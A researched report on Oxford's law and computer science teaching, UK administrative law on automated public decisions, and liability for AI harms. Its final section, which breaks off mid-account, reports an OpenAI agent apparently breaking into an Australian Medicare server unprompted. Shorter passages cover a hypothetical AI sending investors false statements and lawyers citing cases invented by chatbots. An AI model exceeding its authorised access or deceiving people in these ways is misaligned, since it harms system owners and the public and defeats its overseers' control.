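Williams and Janeček, who ran the course with Melham, wrote in 2021 that it had succeeded in addressing the skills gaps found in the interviews. They had surveyed the first 24 students before and after the course, but neither their chapter nor the longer article with Keep gives the scores or the number of students who answered. They also did not compare these students with similar students who had not taken the course. Williams and Janeček support their claim by describing how the teaching matches each of the five needs and by quoting students. They are more careful about commercial awareness, saying only that they "hope" the final presentations develop it.

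The comments are mostly warm. One law student said their understanding of the law had grown "by leaps and bounds", and a computer scientist valued having to ask higher-level questions about code and mathematics. The most convincing comment is a mixed one from a law student, which sounds less like politeness than the praise does. The student said the worst thing about working with the other discipline was the difference in methods, language and culture, which sometimes made it hard for the team to agree on important points. The student added that dealing with this had taught them new skills, which is what the course was designed to do.

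Richard Susskind, a well-known writer on the future of legal work who had helped to teach the opening session in 2019, called the 2021 presentations a "triumph of inter-disciplinary teaching and collaboration". Several of the 2021 teams hoped to develop their products further, but the department does not name any that became a business.

Students clearly want the course, which was heavily oversubscribed in its early years and is running for the eighth time in 2026–27. But its popularity doesn't show that students learn from it, and those who choose an optional course in a second discipline are probably already curious about that discipline.

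Oxford could have tested the course quite cheaply, because it had more applicants than places. It could have chosen among them by lottery, then given all of them the same exercise in March, such as explaining a data protection rule clearly enough for a programmer to build software that follows it. If those who got a place did much better, the course would be the likely reason. With only a couple of dozen places a year, Oxford would probably have needed to combine several years' results. It is reasonable to believe that students learned to work with the other discipline, since they spent five months doing it, but without such a test nobody can say how much they gained or how long the gain lasted.

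### From short courses to a degree

In 2021 the people behind the course, Janeček and colleagues, wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether Legal Technologists needed a degree-level qualification, or how many employers would want them by the time the first students graduated. They thought lawyers would probably pick up the skills gradually through professional training. If a full qualification emerged, they expected it to suit graduates best.

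The team therefore began by teaching working lawyers. In 2020 it set up the Oxford LawTech Education Programme, which it ran online with the Department of Computer Science. Almost 700 people took part in the pilot, from organisations including Slaughter and May and the Government Legal Department, which advises ministers and civil servants. One of the programme's two modules was about commercial law firms. The other covered the use of algorithms in the public sector, and was closer to the MSc's subject than most of the student course.

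The programme had taught more than 1,300 legal professionals by September 2026, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Preparing lawyers for a tech-enhanced future* (2026). The pilot must have taught more than half of them, if the two totals count people in the same way. The modules now last ten weeks and cover how modern AI works, how different countries regulate it and the ethical problems AI raises. A newer, narrower module, OLTEP Essentials, covers generative AI in law firms, particularly what happens to clients' confidential data, which partly makes up for what the five needs left out.

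At some point after 2021, the team behind the course was "gathering evidence for a full MSc in Law and Computer Science", according to *Education at the Interface*, which was written after Janeček had moved to the University of Bristol. That degree would have been a natural extension of the course, run by the same two departments.

By the time Oxford surveyed the public about a new degree, the Faculty of Law's partner was DPIR. The Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) posted the survey on Bluesky on 4 August 2025, and DPIR asked for replies by 18 September. In December the faculty wrote that the success of the Law and Computer Science course had "paved the way" for the MSc. It added that the degree would involve close work with the Centre for Advanced Social Science Methods (CASSM), a new DPIR centre that brings computer scientists into social science research.

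Oxford has not said why it changed partners or what became of the proposed MSc in Law and Computer Science. Williams's view that AI governance needs several disciplines explains why a political science department belongs in the degree, but not why the Department of Computer Science isn't one of the two running it. The joint option continues in 2026–27 for students on other degrees.

It is fair to say that the trial course "paved the way" for the MSc's teaching. Williams helped to found the course and will co-direct the MSc, which keeps the practice of having mixed teams work on a real problem. The research supports the degree less well, because the researchers asked law firms what they needed to serve clients, and the MSc is also meant to train regulators and policymakers. The 2025 survey was a chance to ask employers other than law firms, and to answer the question about demand that the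 researchers had left open in 2021. Neither of the departments' announcements in August 2026 included the survey's results.

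## Accountability and public benefit when governments use AI, 2020–2026

People affected by a public body's decision can ask an English judge to check whether it was lawful, a procedure called judicial review. If a public body refused a family a flat, the judge would not consider whether the family deserved it more than the household that got it. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams compares judicial review to refereeing, because the judge steps in when a public body breaks a rule, not when the judge dislikes the result.

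Judges developed most of the rules of administrative law for human officials. A council must have the power to make a decision, follow a fair procedure, consider what is relevant, ignore what isn't, and reach a reasonable result. It can't hand the decision to somebody else or apply a policy so rigidly that it ignores unusual cases. When a human decides, a judge can read the file and see whether the officer considered a piece of evidence, such as a hospital letter. A machine-learning system, which works out its own rules from past cases, may leave only a score. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to such decisions.

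English law has no general duty to give reasons, though Parliament has imposed one for many kinds of decision and judges sometimes require reasons as a matter of fairness. A council could give the family a reason by telling them that the system gave them 41 points and the flat needed 60, but this wouldn't help them discover the misread letter.

Data protection law requires organisations to assess the risks in writing before using personal data in ways that could seriously affect people. It also gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Those rights don't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so a council has an incentive to add an official who clicks "approve".

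Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This public sector equality duty requires them to consider equality and find out what they need to know to do so, but not to achieve equality. When they buy software, the supplier often owns the information that would reveal discrimination, a problem that came before the Court of Appeal in 2020.

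### The Bridges case on facial recognition

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was twice near facial recognition cameras that South Wales Police were trying out in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The software picked faces out of live video and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. It deleted the image almost immediately if there was no match. Otherwise a person, usually a police officer, compared the two pictures and decided whether to act. The police used the system about 50 times in two years and may have scanned 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police Press Summary* (2020). Their watchlists included wanted suspects, as well as vulnerable people and "persons of possible interest" to police intelligence.

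Bridges was not on a watchlist. He argued that the police had breached his right to private life, data protection law and the equality duty. The High Court rejected all his arguments in 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously accepted three of his five grounds of appeal.

He won his private-life claim because the police had given themselves too much freedom. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a public body may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". An Act of Parliament, a code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies all applied, but none made clear where officers could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist.

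Bridges lost on whether the interference was proportionate. The judges agreed with the High Court that the possible benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. They weighed the benefits of the whole scheme against the harm to one man. A court hearing one man's claim may have to do that, but anyone judging the public benefit would also have to consider the effect on the other people whose faces were scanned.

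Bridges succeeded on the ground that the police's data protection impact assessment, the written study of risks, was deficient, because the police had written it on the assumption that they were not infringing Article 8. His complaint about a policy document that the Data Protection Act 2018 requires failed because both incidents happened before that Act came into force and the High Court had not needed to decide the point.

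The ruling on the equality duty matters most to public bodies that buy software. Williams recounts that a police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men. The officer attributed many of the women's false alerts to two people with generic faces that matched easily. About 98% of both the correct and the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no bias.

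His figures couldn't show that, because nobody knew how many people from other ethnic groups had passed the cameras. The software had deleted their images. About three of the false alerts concerned people from these groups, which would be a very low rate if 50,000 of them had passed and a very high one if 100 had. The supplier told the court that it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but withheld the details as commercially sensitive.

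The Court of Appeal understood the supplier's concern but held that it didn't excuse the police, who could not delegate their equality duty. Having officers check each alert didn't excuse them either, because people also make mistakes in identifying faces. The judges said the police should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though they had seen no clear evidence that it was.

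Tomlinson (2020) called *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology. The court formally declared how the police had broken the law but did not ban the technology. To use the cameras lawfully, the police needed clear rules on where they could use them and who could be on a watchlist, a proper impact assessment and a serious check for bias. The College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the South Wales and London forces and reported in 2023, more than five years after the first cameras went up. It addressed the question of bias that the judges said the police should have investigated. It found no significant differences by race or sex at stricter settings, but at looser settings the software wrongly flagged Black people more often.

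### The 2020 school grades

Two days after the Bridges judgment, students in England received grades for their A-levels, the exams that most English students take before university. The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, calculated the grades with a formula. The formula used ordinary statistics rather than AI in the modern sense, but anyone who uses software to make decisions about people could repeat its main fault.

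For each subject, schools sent Ofqual the grade teachers thought each student would have achieved and a ranking of the students. Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so it relied mostly on the rankings. It took the spread of each school's grades in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted it if the current students had done better or worse than earlier ones in their exams at 16. Then it assigned the resulting grades to students in rank order.

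If 5% of a school's maths students had typically achieved an A*, the top grade, 20% an A, 40% a B and 35% a C, a class of 20 similar students would get one A*, four As, eight Bs and seven Cs. The student ranked sixth would get a B even if the teachers were sure that student would have got an A. At a school where nobody had achieved an A* in three years, even an outstanding student would probably not get one.

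Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' grades for those and a mixture of teachers' grades and past results for slightly larger classes. This helped private schools, which have more small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools.

Ofqual's formula lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, though about 3.5% of all the teachers' grades fell by two or more. Many students lost university places, there were protests, and campaigners threatened judicial review. On 17 August, four days after results day, the government and Ofqual backed down and gave students their teachers' grades, or the calculated ones if those were higher. About 38% of the final grades were A or A*, compared with 25% in 2019.

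Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, uses the case to argue for openness and suggests that secrecy made many such controversies worse. Secrecy doesn't explain this one very well. Ofqual published more than 300 pages on its method on results day, and people who understood the method objected to it because it judged students by how others at their school had done. Publishing the details months earlier, while the formula could still change, might have helped.

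Ofqual's aim had some public benefit. Grades that rise suddenly are unfair to people who took the same exams a year before, and universities had to find places for thousands of extra students after the reversal. But the formula kept grades consistent between years in a way that harmed particular students, who had no good means of showing that they were exceptions.

### Williams's case for adapting the old rules

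Williams, the MSc's co-director from the Faculty of Law, published *Rethinking Administrative Law* in October 2021. Williams argues that judges can apply the existing rules of judicial review to automated decisions, provided they make those rules more precise and learn enough about the technology. Williams doesn't want judges to keep automation out of government, since human officials act on hunches and prejudices too, and an automated system can be more consistent.

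Williams's argument about reasons starts from a 2015 case about prisoners, in which the Supreme Court required "genuine and meaningful disclosure" of why officials had made a decision. So where the law demands this much, for example when someone's liberty is at stake, a public body can't use a system too opaque to provide it. An American dispute gives this argument some support. Teachers in Houston could lose their jobs over scores from a private company's algorithm, and had no meaningful way to check the calculation. After a federal court allowed their case to go to trial in 2017, the school district settled and stopped using the scores.

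The rule about relevance is harder to apply to software. A marketing company found that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted to leave the European Union in 2016. Suppose a public decision depended on how someone had voted. Software might predict the vote from sauce purchases, perhaps more accurately than an official could by other means. An official who used sauce purchases would seem to be considering something irrelevant, because buying sauce doesn't cause anyone to vote a particular way. Williams thinks the law doesn't yet have a good answer to whether accuracy is enough to make such information relevant.

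The rule against rigid policies closely fits the school grades. Williams contrasts automated decisions with prescribing the cancer drug vemurafenib, which works only for patients whose tumours have a certain mutation, so doctors test each patient for the mutation first. When software predicts that a person belongs to a category, there is often no such test, so a prediction that sounds personal is about people like that person. Judges could use the rule to insist that somebody consider the individual case.

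Williams also expects judges to defer less to officials who use software. An officer may weigh disability against overcrowding without saying how, but someone designing a points system has to write the weights down, and a judge can then question them. We can measure bias much more precisely in software than in an officer, and Williams argues that this strengthens the duty to measure it. A faulty system also affects many more people than one bad officer.

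Bridges left a practical problem because a supplier may refuse to show its data to every police force that asks. Williams suggests an independent body that could inspect confidential data and award a "kitemark", a British term for a safety certificate. Using a certified system would then satisfy the equality duty. No such scheme existed in 2021.

The strongest objection is that courts are the wrong place to control automated decisions. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, considers judicial review "not well-suited" to such decisions. A judge can act only when somebody sues, normally within three months, and people can't sue over software they don't know about. *AI and automation* (Leslie, 2024) reports research by the Public Law Project, a legal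 charity, which found that the existing routes to a remedy were not working properly, largely because of a lack of transparency.

Even a strong case may produce no ruling. Campaigners threatened to sue over the school grades and went to court over a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications. The government dropped both systems in 2020 before any hearing, so other public bodies learned that such systems were risky but not where the legal limits were.

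Williams could reply that one judgment can guide thousands of later decisions, as Bridges did for police forces across the country, and that the threat of judicial review alone helped remove two bad systems. This is a good reply on standards, because judges can say what the police must find out about their software. But judges are badly placed to inspect the software or discover a fault that nobody has complained about, and the kitemark proposal is more or less an admission of this.

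### Automated decisions under the 2025 Act

Until 2026, data protection law prohibited important decisions made by a computer alone, with some exceptions. Williams concluded in 2021 that a public body would need specific legal authority to make such decisions, because people can't freely consent when the state has so much power over them. In the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Parliament replaced the prohibition with a general permission, subject to safeguards. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions.

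The Act covers a "significant decision", one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation must then:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

Stricter rules protect sensitive data, including health data. A computer alone can't make a significant decision using such data unless one of two conditions is met. Either the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The hospital letter contains health data, so the council could not let its system refuse the family without meeting one of these conditions. It would have more freedom with a tool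 that used only income and the number of bedrooms.

All of this depends on what counts as meaningful involvement. An officer who reads the file and sometimes overrules the score is clearly involved, while one who approves 200 scores an hour, spending 18 seconds on each, is not. Many officers fall between the two, reading some files and trusting the system on the rest. The Act adds only a requirement to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that particular arrangements do or do not qualify.

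The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has been consulting on new guidance since March 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment*, published in May 2026, refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is worrying because the four safeguards don't apply when the involvement is meaningful. The family could lose their right under this Act to contest the score because an officer had considered it, even if the officer did so badly.

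The police have weaker obligations. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime or protecting national security, if a human properly reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so the rules on entirely automated decisions don't apply if an officer could have intervened but never did.

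### The government's transparency records

Since 2021 the UK government has had a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use and why they use them. It made the form compulsory for central government departments and, in a narrower range of cases, for arm's-length bodies, which are agencies that work at some distance from ministers. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes several of these tools, including one that helps choose which garages to inspect for poor vehicle testing and another that suggests guidance to British people abroad.

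Departments were slow to start publishing records but have sped up. There were just over 70 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and 125 by spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136, from 73 public bodies. The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool they had identified by March 2025 as covered by the rules.

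That is progress, but it leaves several gaps. Departments themselves identified the tools, so nobody outside government can say how many they missed. The December deadline didn't apply to tools found after March 2025 or to those of arm's-length bodies. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance also allows exemptions, for example where publication would harm law enforcement or commercial interests.

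The guidance only encourages councils to publish records, which is the largest gap for the refused family. A 2019 investigation by *The Guardian*, which Williams cites, found algorithms in use at 140 of 408 councils, though some later scrapped them. When Data in Government described the latest batch of records in May 2025, only 10 came from local and devolved government combined. Even with a perfect record, the family would learn only that the council used a scoring tool and roughly how it worked, and would still have to ask how the tool had assessed their letter.

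In September 2025 the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) included a project on automated decisions in the public sector. The commission called creating a legal framework for them "the most significant current challenge in public law", as Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions* reported. In 2021 the Public Law Project had sent the commission a list of the duties that already applied. They range from fairness to data protection and are scattered across court judgments and several Acts. A single framework would make them easier for an official to follow, but the commission can only recommend one, and Parliament would have to pass it.

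### Judging whether a project benefits the public

A lawful AI system can still waste public money. To judge whether a project is worthwhile, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it, who gained or lost, and the full cost. The evaluator should also compare it with cheaper alternatives. If a council's main problem is illegible letters from applicants, a better form might help more than an AI system.

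Costs are easy to understate. Suppose, for illustration, that the housing system costs £120,000 a year and saves officers 4,000 hours of work, worth £25 an hour. The council gains £100,000 of staff time but loses £20,000 overall. If officers also spend 1,000 hours checking low scores, the loss grows to £45,000. But if quicker decisions mean that 500 homes each stand empty for one week less, at a rent of £110 a week, the council gains another £55,000 and comes out £10,000 ahead. The calculation leaves out any harm to the family whose letter the system misread.

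In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 civil servants from 12 organisations used an AI assistant for three months in late 2024 to write documents, summarise meetings and search for information. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or roughly 13 working days a year, according to the results published in June 2025.

The trial had no control group, and participants estimated the 26 minutes themselves. A civil servant who gets a first draft in seconds will notice the time saved, but may not count the time spent correcting it. The figures also don't show how people used the time they saved. The public benefited if they answered more of its letters, but probably not if they wrote longer memos.

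A smaller evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, published that August, looked more closely at the work by combining surveys and interviews with observed tasks. The department had given out 1,000 licences for the same product. Users wrote e-mails and summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without the assistant, but they did worse at analysing data in spreadsheets. Most users were satisfied with the assistant, but the evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. The two evaluations could well both be right, since minutes saved by individuals need not add up to more work done by an office. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so a new trial might well find larger gains, but it would need the same comparison with people who didn't have the tool.

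### Why AI tools stall after the pilot

On 16 November 2026 the university published *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, a comment by Philippa Webb, a professor at its Blavatnik School of Government. Webb (2026) argues that many public-interest AI tools never get beyond the pilot stage, and that more of them might come into use if developers worked with communities from the start.

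Webb has some experience of this. With the barrister Amal Clooney, Webb founded the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, which is building a WhatsApp chatbot to help women and children in Malawi get legal support, according to AI Week's *Harnessing AI to Advance Justice* (2026). Early involvement would matter there because a developer in Oxford might produce excellent legal answers without knowing that a woman might share her phone with the husband she wants protection from. Her neighbours could point that out before anyone wrote code.

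Majumdar's *Why AI Built to Help Gets Shelved* describes a 2026 interview study that largely fits Webb's view. The team spoke to 26 researchers about 38 projects in areas such as public health and conservation. Almost all of them had a project that never left the lab, and technology was rarely the reason. Majumdar also cites a McKinsey analysis of more than 600 such projects, of which 72% stalled before real use. The team interviewed researchers but not the communities, so the study can't show how many projects would have survived if the communities had been involved earlier.

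Other obstacles have little to do with consultation. *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, describes a pilot that considered using facial recognition to distribute food rations but abandoned the idea because it couldn't get access to a database. A more successful example is ALICE, a Brazilian system that looks for suspicious government purchases. Its designers limited the number of cases it flags to what human auditors could realistically investigate, which required understanding the auditors' workload more than the public's views.

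People who live with a tool may also decide they don't want it. The University of Warwick reported on a study in which residents of British and Australian cities looked for AI, such as sensors and smart billboards, in their own streets. Many were interested in it but thought it served the technology itself or national and global interests more than local people. If a council hears this during a pilot, stopping may be the right decision, and counting the project as a failure would give officials a reason not to stop the next one.

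## Legal responsibility for harm done by AI, 2018–2026

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system in England, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Someone harmed by AI has to find a human or an organisation to hold responsible and prove whatever the relevant area of law requires. Lawyers use the term "liability gap" for a case in which nobody is liable. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper, considers where such gaps might arise but proposes no reforms.

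A year later, a group of barristers was more confident about the existing law. They wrote the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published the statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The barristers concluded that English law can already deal with most unintended harm caused by AI. The statement isn't binding, and few cases have reached the courts to test it. It also excludes public authorities' use of AI, so it doesn't cover the council that misread a family's hospital letter.

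### Contract and negligence

A claim in contract is usually the simplest. The claimant has to show that the other side broke a promise and that this caused a loss. If a supplier promised that its software would read 99% of letters correctly and it reads 90%, the buyer doesn't need to know why. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce thought AI posed no special difficulty here. Whittaker was in the expert group that advised it.

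A contract normally protects only the people who made it, and the stronger side often writes the terms. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

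Someone without a contract usually has to claim in negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of harm. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case of a woman who fell ill after finding a snail in her ginger beer, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe this duty to a consumer it has never dealt with. The Law Commission cites the case to show that long supply chains are not a new problem for the law.

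AI supply chains can be much longer, though. The Law Commission imagines a healthcare provider that uses an AI system to diagnose patients. One company built the underlying general-purpose model, another adapted it to read scans, and a third prepared the data. The provider owes the patient a duty of care but may have used the system sensibly. The data company may have caused the mistake, yet it is unclear whether it owes the patient anything.

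The taskforce's final statement largely solves this problem for hospital patients. A hospital has a duty to treat its patients safely, and it can't hand that duty over to anyone else. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done by AI even if its decision to use the AI was not negligent. Customers of an ordinary business generally don't have this protection.

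The taskforce expects the developer of a narrow application, such as a tool for reading chest scans, to be liable for foreseeable harm more often than the developer of a general-purpose model that somebody else put to an unexpected use. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

### When nobody was careless

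The Law Commission's most useful example is a cleaning robot that injures an infant. The makers tested it thoroughly, designed it to avoid people, and had never seen it hurt anyone. Nobody can find out whether it mistook the child for rubbish or worked out that the home would stay cleaner if the child couldn't make a mess.

The law requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and it is quite foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child. The claim is more likely to fail because the makers weren't careless than because the harm was unforeseeable. If they took every reasonable precaution, they didn't breach their duty, and the family gets nothing. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, mentioned the same gap when he presented it, the Law Gazette reported.

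The Law Commission points out that the law leaves plenty of other accidents uncompensated, so a gap isn't necessarily a fault. But the robot's makers can absorb the loss much more easily than the family can. If they sell a million robots and one causes an injury worth £500,000, covering it would add 50p to the price of each robot.

Causation can also be hard to prove. The claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Suppose a data company mislabelled some scans, a developer skipped a test, and the system then missed a tumour. The patient may be unable to prove that either mistake made the difference on its own.

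English judges have relaxed the rule before. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, often couldn't tell which of several employers had exposed them to the fatal fibres, so the courts allowed them to claim from any employer that had materially increased the risk. In some other cases it is enough that a defendant "materially contributed" to the harm. Mishcon de Reya notes that the taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why this couldn't apply to AI.

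Lavy said the gap over causation was more theoretical than real. When the taskforce consulted on its draft, APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, had objected that an injured person can't easily prove a defect in software without access to it, and that access is particularly hard to get before a case starts. This seems the more serious problem for ordinary claimants, because a judge can relax the test for causation only after somebody has paid for lawyers and technical experts to bring the case.

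### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Professionals' existing duty to work with reasonable skill and care covers their use of AI, and may eventually cover their failure to use it. The taskforce thought a professional could be liable for doing a task without AI when a competent colleague would have used it. The Law Commission asks what should happen to a doctor who wrongly rejects an AI system's diagnosis of a tumour, especially if the system usually reads such scans better than doctors do.

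The High Court had a much easier question in June 2025, when it considered two cases together. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister for a homeless man seeking housing from a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other case, an £89 million claim involving Qatar National Bank, a solicitor had relied on research that his own client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious.

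The judges relied on existing law. Lawyers must not mislead the court, so they have to check that the cases they cite are real, whether they found them in a library or with a chatbot. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them.

None of the difficulties with the cleaning robot arose. The court knew who had signed the documents, and anyone could look up a case in a few minutes. The lawyers were at fault for failing to check, so it did not matter why a language model invents cases.

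The old duties were enough to decide who was to blame for false citations, but they haven't stopped lawyers from making them, and solicitors' regulators were still investigating such citations in 2026. By March 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, was consulting on the use of AI to prepare court documents, according to Pratt (2026) in *Lawyers using AI*.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

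Most crimes require a particular state of mind, such as intention or knowledge, and prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, for example, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly mislead investors to get them to sign an agreement. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without any employee reading the messages, and learns that false statements increase sales.

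The AI system can't be guilty because it isn't a person. The company may not be guilty either, because none of its staff knew about the lies. Proving recklessness would require showing that the company knew of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. Recklessness would be harder to prove if the company had tested the system thoroughly beforehand.

This gives companies a bad incentive, since managers who read no messages will know less than managers who read some. But a company can't protect itself by ignoring a warning. If an employee had reported ten false messages in March and the company had left the system running until June, prosecutors would have a much better case.

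Parliament can avoid the problem by creating offences that don't depend on knowledge, such as causing death by careless driving, though that offence still requires a person to be driving.

### From the driver to the company

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

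The UK has changed the law for self-driving cars in two stages. The first, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out what went wrong with the software. The insurer might have to, in order to recover its money, but it can afford to hire experts.

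The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed a long review by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, deals mainly with safety and crime. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human watching it. The safety standard must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each type of car has a company responsible for keeping it up to standard.

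While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if it runs a red light. Regulators can instead investigate the company, fine it or suspend the car's authorisation. The user must still insure the car and take over when it gives a proper warning. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds what they need, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to a death.

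So the Act mostly replaces the driver's criminal responsibility with a company's duty to a regulator, rather than simply making the company liable to prosecution for dangerous driving. A bereaved family might find this a poor substitute for a trial. The immunity also wouldn't have helped Vasquez, who was supervising a test car rather than using an authorised one. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

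These rules would be hard to extend to AI in general. Cars have number plates and compulsory insurance, and under the 2024 Act each self-driving car will have a company responsible for it. Someone can run an AI agent from a rented server in another country without any of these.

### Product liability in the EU and England

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claimant has to prove that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused an injury or certain damage to property, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The family with the cleaning robot would have a better claim under this Act than in negligence, because the maker's careful testing would not by itself defeat the claim.

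The Act was written for physical goods, and software on its own probably doesn't count. A patient could therefore have a claim if faulty AI came inside a scanner, but not if the hospital downloaded the same AI separately. This difference is hard to justify.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to deal with problems like these. One, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault and would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved a relevant fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault had caused the system's output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so.

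The revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 to products newly put on the market. It covers software, including AI, however the customer receives it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can still try to prove the opposite.

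This should help people with the expensive part of a case, but only for some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A family that loses a flat because of a bad score can't claim under the directive for the higher rent it pays elsewhere.

Northern Ireland was also due to adopt the new rules by 9 December, according to CMS's *Product liability reform*, because some EU law on goods still applies there after Brexit. A family in Belfast could then have a claim over faulty software that a family in Liverpool would not have.

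The Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act for England and Wales. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the question of whether software should count as a "product". On 8 October 2026, the commission published its provisional view that it should. Under its *Product liability* proposals, downloading would count as supply, online marketplaces could be liable, and people could claim for destroyed or corrupted data. Courts could presume a defect in cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties".

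It is quite normal that nobody can explain an AI system's output, so a court that reads the word "exceptional" strictly might refuse to help the people who most need the presumption. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so England is likely to be years behind the EU.

The government has promised a related consultation for 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, notes that the promise was one bullet point in a 166-page budget document, and that it is unclear whether ministers want to let victims sue, put new duties on software companies, or both.

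### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case is a good test of these rules because nobody seems to have told the agent to do it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government documents. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards typical of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a site that publishes Medicare statistics. It found a way to make the server follow its instructions without an account or password, then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

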